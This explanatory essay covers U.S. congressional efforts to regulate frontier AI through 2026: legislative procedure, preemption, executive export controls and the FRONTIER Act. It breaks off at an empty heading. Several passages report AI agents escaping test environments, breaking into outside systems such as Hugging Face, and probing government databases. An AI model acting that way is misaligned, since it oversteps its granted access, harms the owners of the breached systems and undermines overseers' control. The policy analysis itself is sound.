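# Why national legislatures struggle to regulate AI, and how to estimate whether they will

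## How a federal law is made and where it can stop

As of December 5, 2026, the United States had no general federal law on artificial intelligence (AI). Yet most of the public wants Congress to regulate AI, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). In an exit poll from the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Members of Congress keep introducing AI bills, many with sponsors from both parties. Earlier bills, including ones on deceptive AI in elections and on high-risk systems, failed "despite bipartisan support", according to Hickok and Rotenberg's *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). On December 4, 2026, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats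 set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that more such bills were in circulation, but that there was no consensus on what a final one would contain.

Legislatures struggle to regulate AI partly because a bill needs the consent of a long series of people. If any one of them withholds it, the status quo (the law already in force) remains. Political scientists call it gridlock when a legislature fails to change the law on an issue that is on its agenda. To see where that can happen, suppose that a member of the House of Representatives introduces a bill requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release.

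### From introduction to signature

The standard guide to the stages is *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a primer from the Congressional Research Service, the research office that serves both chambers. The first stage is referral. In the House, the Speaker, who leads the majority party, sends the bill to every committee with authority over some part of it. The Senate usually sends it to the one committee whose subject predominates. Referral seldom kills a bill by itself, but it determines which committees' cooperation the sponsor will need, and many committees have authority over some part of AI. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, has listed committees for national security, cybersecurity, biotechnology, energy, communications, financial markets and workforce development (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).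 The sponsor has some control over referral, because a bill that puts the testing office in the Commerce Department will probably go to different committees from one that puts it in the Energy Department.

Most bills get no further than committee. Each committee receives far more bills than it can study, and the chair decides which ones get attention. A hearing is optional. The decisive step is the markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then decide by majority vote whether to report the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to pass it, so a bill that dies in committee usually leaves no recorded vote. The testing bill stalled because the chair never scheduled it for markup. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a federal AI framework, but no such framework had advanced out of committee by August, according to The Sentinel's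 *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026).

A reported bill goes onto a calendar, a list of bills eligible for debate, and many stay there until they expire. In the House, the majority's leaders choose between two routes to the floor. Under "suspension of the rules", the House debates for 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments, and needs two-thirds of those voting to pass the bill. Under the other route, the Rules Committee, on which the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four, writes a "special rule" that sets the time for debate and the permitted amendments. The House adopts the rule and then passes the bill, each by simple majority. A Speaker who dislikes the testing bill can ordinarily block both routes. In September 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said of the AI companies that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront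 a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

A bill can stall in the Senate because a simple majority cannot cut off debate on it. The majority leader can bring up a bill at once if no senator objects. If one does, the leader must move to proceed to the bill, and senators can debate that motion without limit too. Opponents can filibuster, which means talking or stalling to prevent a vote, on either the motion or the bill. The Senate can end a filibuster through cloture, which normally takes 60 of the 100 senators. Sixteen senators sign a cloture motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and if it succeeds, the bill gets at most 30 more hours. The Senate then holds the final vote, which takes a simple majority. A contested bill may need 60 votes twice, once to start debate and once to end it, and the process takes days that the leader could have given to other business.

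Both chambers must also pass the same text. In most cases the second chamber accepts what the first one sent. If the Senate rewrites the testing bill, say by letting developers choose their own testers, the two chambers either trade amendments or appoint a conference committee. A conference compromise needs the support of a majority of the House's negotiators and a majority of the Senate's. Each chamber must then vote on it again without amending it, which may require another round of cloture in the Senate.

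The president then has 10 days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the president does neither, it becomes law anyway, except in certain cases when Congress has adjourned. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, but it rarely does, so it usually has to accommodate the president well before it passes a bill. President Donald Trump has called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and opposes new restrictions on American AI companies, according to Roll Call. A bill must complete the whole process within one two-year Congress, so any bill still unfinished when the present Congress ends in January 2027 must be reintroduced and start over.

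The November elections will change who holds these positions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. The table compares those numbers with each threshold, assuming every member votes.

| Vote | Votes needed | Democratic seats from January 2027 | Republicans needed |
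|---|---|---|---|
| House passage under a special rule | 218 of 435 | 259 | none |
| House passage under suspension | 290 of 435 | 259 | up to 31 |
| Senate cloture | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate final passage | 51 of 100 | 56 | none |
| Veto override, House | 290 of 435 | 259 | up to 31 |
| Veto override, Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |

The last column is a minimum because it assumes every Democrat votes for the bill, and Democrats disagree among themselves about AI too. Still, the gap between 4 Republican senators and 11 is a fair measure of how much the president's signature matters.

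### Must-pass bills, riders and reconciliation

Members of Congress can also attach a measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress can be relied on to pass every year, such as the annual defense authorization. A senator who would have blocked the testing bill by itself must then decide whether to block the defense bill over it. Senate rules make this easier because in most circumstances amendments there need not concern the subject of the bill. Most legislating in an election year is over by August, according to *Tech* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a news analysis on the California Democrat's website, and after that the defense bill is one of the few bills left to which members can attach other measures. In late 2026 members of both parties were trying to add limits on the export of AI chips to it. The defense bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and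 the leaders who negotiate the final text can quietly drop an attached measure.

An appropriations rider is a condition on one of the annual spending bills, typically a sentence forbidding an agency to spend the money on a particular purpose. Riders mostly restrain the government, and they usually lapse with the fiscal year. Congress could use one to stop the Commerce Department from enforcing a testing rule, but it could not use a funding condition to require testing by a developer that takes no federal money.

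Budget reconciliation is the only one of these routes that avoids the 60 votes. Congress created it in 1974 to bring taxes and spending into line with its budget plan, and because the law limits debate on a reconciliation bill, a simple Senate majority can pass one. But under the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, any senator can object to a provision that is "extraneous" to the budget. If the objection is upheld, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. The Congressional Research Service's guide to the rule lists six kinds of extraneous matter. Two of them would cover most regulation: provisions that change neither spending nor revenue, and provisions whose budget effects are "merely incidental" to their policy effects.

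A provision can fail the second test even if it would have a large effect on the budget. In 2015 House Republicans tried to repeal the requirement that Americans buy health insurance. Repealing it along with a similar requirement for employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, concluded that the effect on 270 million people far outweighed the savings. Cutting the tax penalty for going uninsured to zero was acceptable, though, because a penalty is a budget item. An increase in the federal minimum wage also failed the test.

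A bare command to test frontier models would almost certainly violate the Byrd rule too. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, the same number needed to end a filibuster, so reconciliation would offer no advantage. Conditions attached to money are more likely to survive. The R Street Institute's *Limits of Budget Reconciliation Under the Byrd Rule's "Merely Incidental" Test* gives the example of the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that tied energy tax credits to paying prevailing wages and survived a challenge. Congress could therefore use a simple majority to pay for a federal testing office or to reserve a tax credit for developers that submit to tests, though a company could skip the tests by forgoing the credit.

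### Statutes, agency rules, executive orders and state laws

News coverage often conflates four kinds of legal instrument that have different effects. A statute is a law that Congress has passed by the process above. It can impose duties on private companies, set penalties, create and fund an agency, and displace state law. Repealing it takes another statute, which faces the same obstacles to passage.

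An agency rule also binds companies, but an agency can issue one only under a power granted by statute. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department used the export powers Congress had already given the executive to issue an interim rule aimed at Chinese AI developers who were renting restricted chips through data centers abroad. Officials can stretch such powers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. This was much faster than anything Congress has managed, but the paper, which calls for a new expert agency, cites the episode as a warning that such action is less stable and less accountable than a statute.

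An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It gives neither the president nor the agencies new powers, and a later president can revoke it. In December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to act against state AI laws by March 11. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported that only the Justice Department met the deadline, by setting up a task force to challenge those laws in court. The order could lead to lawsuits against state laws but, as is typical of executive orders, could not cancel them. The framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 had even less legal force, because it created no compliance obligations and did not change the law (Morgan Lewis, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026).

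States can regulate for health and safety without permission from Congress. California and New York require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and an Illinois law will soon require them to hire independent auditors. A state cannot control exports or bind companies that do no business there, but developers sell nationally and few would want to leave California. The main threat to a state law is that federal law can override it.

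### Preemption: floors and ceilings

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) divides it into two kinds. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation specifies which state laws it overrides. It is implied when courts infer it, either because federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for the states or because a state law conflicts with federal law. If the testing bill doesn't address preemption, judges are left to decide which state laws it overrides.

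Congress can set a floor, which displaces only weaker state rules, or a ceiling, which displaces stricter ones as well. According to a Duke University guide (2022), Congress usually drafts a floor as an express preemption clause plus a "savings clause" that preserves stricter state laws. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, states may require cleaner water than the federal standard does but may not allow dirtier water, as ChangeLab Solutions explains. If the testing bill required one test before release and a state required a further test every three months, the state's extra tests would remain in force under a floor but not under a ceiling.

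In 2016, less than a month after Vermont's labeling requirement for genetically modified food took effect, President Barack Obama signed a law that barred such state rules and substituted a much weaker federal one. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) examine this case and several others in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* They find that Congress does not typically preempt state laws without setting a federal rule in their place, and that a federal rule is most likely when industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single national one. The best time for Congress to act is after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply and before they become entrenched. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins judged that state laws on model development did not yet conflict. Three large states have since passed laws on frontier developers, but the duties are similar enough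 that a company can probably meet them all, which weakens the pressure for a federal rule.

Preemption is therefore what the industry would gain from a deal, but it loses votes elsewhere. The main bipartisan House bill of 2026 would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). By November the bill's Democratic sponsor was reworking it to override only weaker state laws, and the Republican co-sponsor had not signed on.

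### Four things called paralysis

People who call Congress paralyzed over AI may mean that its members cannot agree, lack time, or lack knowledge, or that its leaders prefer to do nothing. McConnell and ’t Hart (2019), in *Inaction and public policy*, make similar distinctions for governments in general. They class stalemate as "imposed" inaction, a shortage of tools or resources as "reluctant", failure to notice a problem as "inadvertent", and deliberate restraint as either "calculated" or "ideological". They warn that people will dispute which label fits a given case, as they do in the AI debate.

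Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said in September 2026 that his committee was working toward a markup and that "the question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?" John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution close enough to get a vote, and cited the tight schedule and other priorities. Time was a real constraint that year because Congress had to deal with the Iran war and government funding before the elections, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) noted in April. But leaders set the schedule, so when they say there is no time for a bill, it is often because they gave priority to something else.

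Luján argues that AI is advancing faster than the Senate's committees and technical staff can evaluate it, and that the trouble "is not a lack of congressional interest". NPR found that Senate staff may use three AI chat services, but the chamber's security office has not approved agent tools, which carry out tasks by themselves and are at the center of the regulatory debate. These limits are a handicap, but they are weaker evidence that a lack of expertise stops bills, since members have written plenty of them.

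Johnson's remark about self-policing and Trump's opposition are both examples of deliberate choice. If leaders keep the issue off the agenda, that is not, strictly speaking, gridlock. Supporters of regulation make such choices too. In March 2026 Lieu, who was helping to write the Democrats' AI framework, made clear that he thought his party should wait until the next Congress, when it would have more leverage over the terms.

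## Deciding what would count as an effective AI law

Whether Congress has failed on AI depends on what people expected it to pass. If any AI law counts, Congress has already passed at least two. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, passed as part of a defense authorization, set up a coordinating office and an advisory committee. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes online platforms remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones. People who call Congress paralyzed have stronger laws in mind, but they disagree on which ones. According to Lau and colleagues, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports, liability rules and a government power to halt the riskiest models. Other proposals call only for publishing safety plans.

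### A scale of four outcomes

It helps to grade laws by how much they can make a company do.

| Grade | What the law does | A real measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Study or advice | Creates an office, committee or report, and asks nothing of companies | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 |
| 2. Disclosure | Makes companies publish or report information | California's law on frontier developers |
| 3. Safety duty with penalties | Makes companies do something to prevent harm, or pay | Take It Down Act, with its 48-hour deadline for removing images |
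| 4. Enforced duty | As grade 3, and officials have used it against a company | The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, under a 2018 law |

The grades measure a law's force but not its scope. The Take It Down Act ranks above California's law even though it deals with one kind of image and does nothing about dangerous models. The example for grade 4 is also awkward, because Congress did not write the export law with AI models in mind. A strict judge could say that no federal duty written for frontier developers has reached grade 3.

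Grade 4 is also hard to score because an absence of fines could mean that every company obeys the law or that nobody enforces it. Inspections and demands for documents are better evidence than fines, and the agency needs enough staff to carry them out.

For most purposes, it makes sense to call an AI law "effective" if it reaches grade 3 for frontier developers. This is the lowest grade that requires a company to change how it treats its models, and a judge can score it on the day a bill becomes law.

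### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The usual explanation for missing laws is the pacing problem, which is that technology tends to change faster than the institutions that make law for it. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) quotes Wallach and Marchant (2019), who describe regulatory systems that "fail to put in place appropriately tailored regulatory measures" before a new technology begins to affect society. Some activities then fall under outdated rules and others under none.

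The European Union's AI Act shows how this happens even when a legislature does act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with a scheme that sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. Foundation models took off while lawmakers were negotiating. These are general models that other companies build products on, so they have no single use to sort by, and the negotiators had to add provisions for them before approval in March 2024. Reuel and Undheim argue that if the boom had come after enactment, the Act might have been largely ineffective for such models. The final text defines the riskiest models by training computation (more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations). The Commission can amend this threshold, though Reuel and Undheim mistakenly criticize the Act for having no way to revise it. Letting an agency update the number is one way to ease the pacing problem, if the agency uses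 that power.

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) is skeptical of the idea that law is in a race with technology, since many inventions, such as the electric can opener, need no legal response. Legal problems arise when a technology makes new conduct possible. The conduct may need a special law, as railroads did. It may be unclear how existing rules apply to it, or those rules may cover too much or too little, or rest on a premise that is no longer true. Courts can often resolve uncertainty themselves, but special rules usually require a legislature, so it matters which kind of problem AI causes.

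Moving faster would not fully solve the problem, for a reason the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, rules are easy to impose because few people have built businesses or habits around it, but nobody yet knows which harms to guard against. The first draft of the AI Act was written at this stage. By the time the harms are plain, investment and jobs depend on the technology as it is, and changing it is hard.

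Fast growth makes the dilemma worse by shortening the time between when legislators know enough to regulate and when it is too late. Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* that epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than the flu. The International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off or shrink during a decade when it grew about 25% a year. A disclosure duty partly resolves the dilemma because it imposes little burden early on and produces the information that a later safety rule would need. Someone who worries most about uninformed rules could reasonably settle for grade 2 for now.

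### The case that no new law is needed

A legislature that passes no new AI statute has not necessarily failed. Sarah Kreps argues in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies* (2024) that Congress rarely writes new law for a new technology and usually doesn't have to. For example, the Copyright Act of 1976 supplies the four-factor test for deciding whether companies may train models on copyrighted work. She describes Congress as working by "fire alarm," waiting for the public, the press or interest groups to complain.

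Companies meanwhile respond to their users. In 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, a feature that told people's friends what they had bought on other sites. A security researcher exposed how it worked, almost 70,000 people signed a petition, advertisers pulled out, and within weeks Facebook let users turn it off. It later shut Beacon down and paid $9.5 million to settle a lawsuit, all without a new law. Kreps makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which no existing law fitted, so Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. She thinks older laws can cover AI, which she describes as "new wine that can fit in older bottles".

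Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and offers "a defense of doing less". He argues that the general law of negligence, contract and fraud already applies to AI, and that judges can extend it case by case. In his view, legislators who act early are "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". Big companies then shape the rules to suit themselves, and agencies are slow to revise them. He thinks new law should be "rare, modest, and general". AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, also argues that regulation can favor big companies, citing the safety accord that leading AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026. The accord's four layers of controls match what the largest developers already have, it argues, so turning them into law would mostly burden smaller rivals.

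This argument is strong for copyright, defamation and fraud, and much weaker for catastrophic risk. Facebook's users could see what Beacon did and get it stopped. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon, criminal law would apply to the user, but it would not have made the developer test for the danger beforehand. Courts also act only after harm. The prospect of a lawsuit does make companies careful in advance, as Dickinson's side can argue, but only up to the sum a company could pay, and only where victims can trace the harm to its model.

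Fire-alarm oversight also depends on someone noticing the problem. After a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their limits, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organization, called voluntary reports from companies insufficient. In remarks published by LawAI, Arnold asked for mandatory reports and powers to investigate. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others without waiting for a new statute, which supports Kreps's view. But according to AI Central, OpenAI's agents had by then spent months probing government databases, including Australia's national healthcare system.

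Kreps does have a good point about drafting. A clear line, which strategists call a firebreak, separates conventional from nuclear weapons, and nobody has found a similar line for AI. Any statute on catastrophic risk has to use a stand-in for danger, such as computing power or revenue, so it will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

### What executive action did in June 2026

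If old statutes fall short, the president might fill the gap without Congress. Trump tried two ways of doing so within two weeks.

On June 2 the president ordered agencies to design a voluntary review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The review section of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not authorize mandatory licensing, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

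Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. A tester, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials considered the flaw serious, but Anthropic said it exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. On June 26, Commerce restored access to Mythos for roughly 100 vetted American organizations (Lau, Frame and Lennett 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It lifted all the controls on June 30 but reserved the right to reconsider.

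It is doubtful that the controls made anyone safer. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argued that they hurt people who used the models to defend against cyberattacks.

The legal basis for the June controls was plausible but thin. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce most likely relied on rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which let it impose a license requirement on one company by letter, with no public comment. Those rules fit a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send requests to the company's servers, and export controls have not traditionally covered that kind of remote use. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to cover it. A legal technology firm with developers in Canada sued over the June controls, and four House members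 from both parties demanded the legal grounds. The 2018 act gave officials wide discretion and set no standard for AI models. A better statute could have specified the power and the conditions for using it.

Executive policy is also easy to reverse. Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* (2026) notes that Trump revoked President Joe Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. In June he changed course without a new order. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticizes the administration for choosing voluntary review and then reaching for "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". A statute would have outlasted both decisions, but so would any mistakes in it, which is Collingridge's dilemma again.

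A statute would have helped most by making the rules predictable. Soon after the Anthropic episode, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to a few vetted organizations, and OpenAI complied, although review was formally voluntary. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI plan, said the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". The administration finished its review framework in August but had still not published it on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it, including which models it covered, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

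People briefed on the text told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it applied to closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Congress also writes vague laws, but it has to publish them. In September Axios reported that the text included no process for companies to report incidents publicly, so it would do little to inform the press and public on whom Kreps relies.

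### Writing a definition that two judges would score alike

A forecast needs an outcome that two people, working separately from the same documents, would score the same way. These questions settle most disputes in advance:

1. **Which instrument counts?** Say "a federal statute" if that is what you mean, and decide whether a provision inside a defense bill qualifies.
2. **Whom must it bind?** Name the threshold in computing power or revenue, or name companies it must cover.
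3. **What must they do?** One test is whether a company could break the law even after truthfully publishing everything. If it could not, the law is only a disclosure duty.
4. **What happens if they refuse?** Set a minimum, such as a fine or a court order.
5. **By what date, and which date?** A bill may become law years before its duties apply. Comparisons with earlier technologies also need a rule for when to start the clock.
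6. **What if it weakens state law?** Decide whether a federal law still counts if it displaces stricter state rules.
7. **What evidence of enforcement is enough?** If you require enforcement, say whether an investigation will do or only a penalty.

A usable forecasting question might be: "Will a federal statute become law before January 3, 2029 that requires at least one frontier developer to submit a model to outside safety tests and fix serious faults the tests reveal, with fines for refusing?" The September 2026 accord would not count, because it has no legal weight, as Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, though Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, but the accord would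 not count even if they did.

The draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026 is harder to classify. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Two judges would agree that it binds frontier developers and has penalties, but they could disagree on whether an audit is a safety duty or a thorough kind of disclosure. Under the definition above, that depends on whether a company must fix what the auditor finds.

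## Recording what Congress has done with AI bills

Congress has passed several AI laws since 2018, but until 2025 they dealt with research and the government's own use of the technology. A 2018 defense authorization set up a commission on AI and national security. Congress enacted the National AI Initiative Act on January 1, 2021, as part of a defense bill that Trump had vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI. A 2022 law told the government to train its purchasing staff in AI. All of these are grade 1 laws.

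Members of Congress talked about AI far more than they legislated on it. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted 173 pieces of legislation in the 2019–20 Congress that focused on AI or mentioned it. Committees commissioned 70 reports on AI, and the Congressional Research Service published 243 that at least mentioned it. Because a passing reference was enough for a bill to be counted, the legislation total is weak evidence of how many members wanted to regulate AI.

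After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, regulation looked more likely. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, even OpenAI was calling for licenses for powerful frontier models in 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman came to the first one. Schumer said afterward that everyone in the room raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. But the roadmap he and three other senators published in May 2024 was mostly about spending. They called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense and left it to the committees to write rules.

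A House task force led by Obernolte and Lieu finished in December 2024 with 89 recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding rules, complained in *The cost of congressional inaction on AI legislation* that such reports "essentially kick the can down the road". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) lists three bills from that Congress, none of which became law: the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, the Future of AI Innovation Act and the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. The first two would have written the government's AI safety institute into law. The third would have required developers of the largest models to guard against biological, nuclear and cyber misuse.

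### One law passed, and a fight over state laws

The Take It Down Act is the clearest success so far. The Senate passed it without objection in February 2025, the House passed it 409–2 in April, and Trump signed it on May 19. It had several advantages that bills on frontier models lack. The harm was easy to picture, the victims could testify, the First Lady campaigned for it, and an existing agency, the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce it. Any of these might explain why it passed, but one case isn't enough to tell which of them mattered.

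Three days after the signing, the House voted 215–214 to pass a budget reconciliation bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. A flat ban would have had trouble with the Byrd rule, so Cruz rewrote it in the Senate as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians from AI imitation, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

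The margin makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. By the time of the vote, the compromise had collapsed and the moratorium was going to lose, so even Cruz voted to remove it. The vote is good evidence that the Senate would not block state laws for years with almost no federal rules to replace them, but we can infer little from it about how senators would vote if preemption came with substantial federal rules.

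Supporters of preemption tried again that fall with the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2026. House Republican leaders looked for a way to include preemption, and Trump publicly urged them on, but members of both parties opposed it and the leaders dropped the idea in early December. On December 11 Trump instead signed the executive order against state AI laws.

In the meantime Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a very different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department and require any developer whose systems cross a threshold of computing power to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. These developers would have to submit their models before releasing them. Of the bills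 described here, it is the most direct attempt to require government testing.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its framework, and Blackburn published a long discussion draft. She had led the effort to kill the moratorium, but now proposed a single federal rulebook coupled with protections for children and artists. When Raw Story asked Cruz whether he wanted a sweeping package or narrower bills, he replied, "We're in the process of figuring that out."

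### The June draft and the July bills

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft. Its four titles covered frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), its safety duties applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. Two software and technology trade groups supported the draft. The labor federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen attacked its three-year block on state laws about AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Lieu and the other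 leaders of a House AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

The sponsors then split the draft into smaller bills for different committees. The part on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Two days earlier, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. One sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited the escape in the announcement from Obernolte's office. The incident may have drawn attention to the bill, but it cannot have led to the bill, because the sponsors had been working on the text since at least June.

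In the same week, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill for testing models before deployment, with voluntary incident reports. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act that week, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes both bills.

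### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of developers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
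| Large | In the past 36 months, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | In the past 36 months, over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

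The computing threshold is ten times the European Union's. Because the upper tiers require both revenue and spending, a company that spent billions on research but sold nothing would have only the duties in the first row, however capable its models were. The frameworks must address "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

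The annual auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, while the licensed verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. To meet the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is very loose, since a model with enormous expected benefits could meet it and still be quite dangerous. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

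The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing and later go to court. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as they arguably did with Anthropic's models in June.

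Breaking the transparency or verification rules would cost up to $1 million per violation per day, and failing to register would cost $10,000 a day. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and sue for penalties themselves.

The bill goes beyond disclosure because a large developer that published a truthful framework and then ignored it would be in violation, so the bill would reach grade 3. It is less clear that the bill would satisfy a forecasting question about outside tests of models, since the verifiers assess a company's practices as a whole and need not test each model before release.

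The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes this design because it draws on specialists outside government and leaves the department to license them and step in only for imminent dangers. The department's new Under Secretary for AI Security would still have to issue three sets of regulations within 180 days, license the verifiers and review every incident report from developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this official in a single line of its definitions. The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made dangerous models cheap to train, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

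The preemption clause is narrower than the one in the June draft. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers about transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting, where these concern catastrophic risk from frontier models. States could not set stricter rules than the federal ones on those subjects. The clause would not affect general laws, rules on how people use AI, laws protecting minors, or states' own purchasing. In their summary, the sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as its targets.

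In August, the Fortune opinion piece *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) warned that preemption could derail otherwise needed legislation. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still in committee in mid-September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

### October to December 2026

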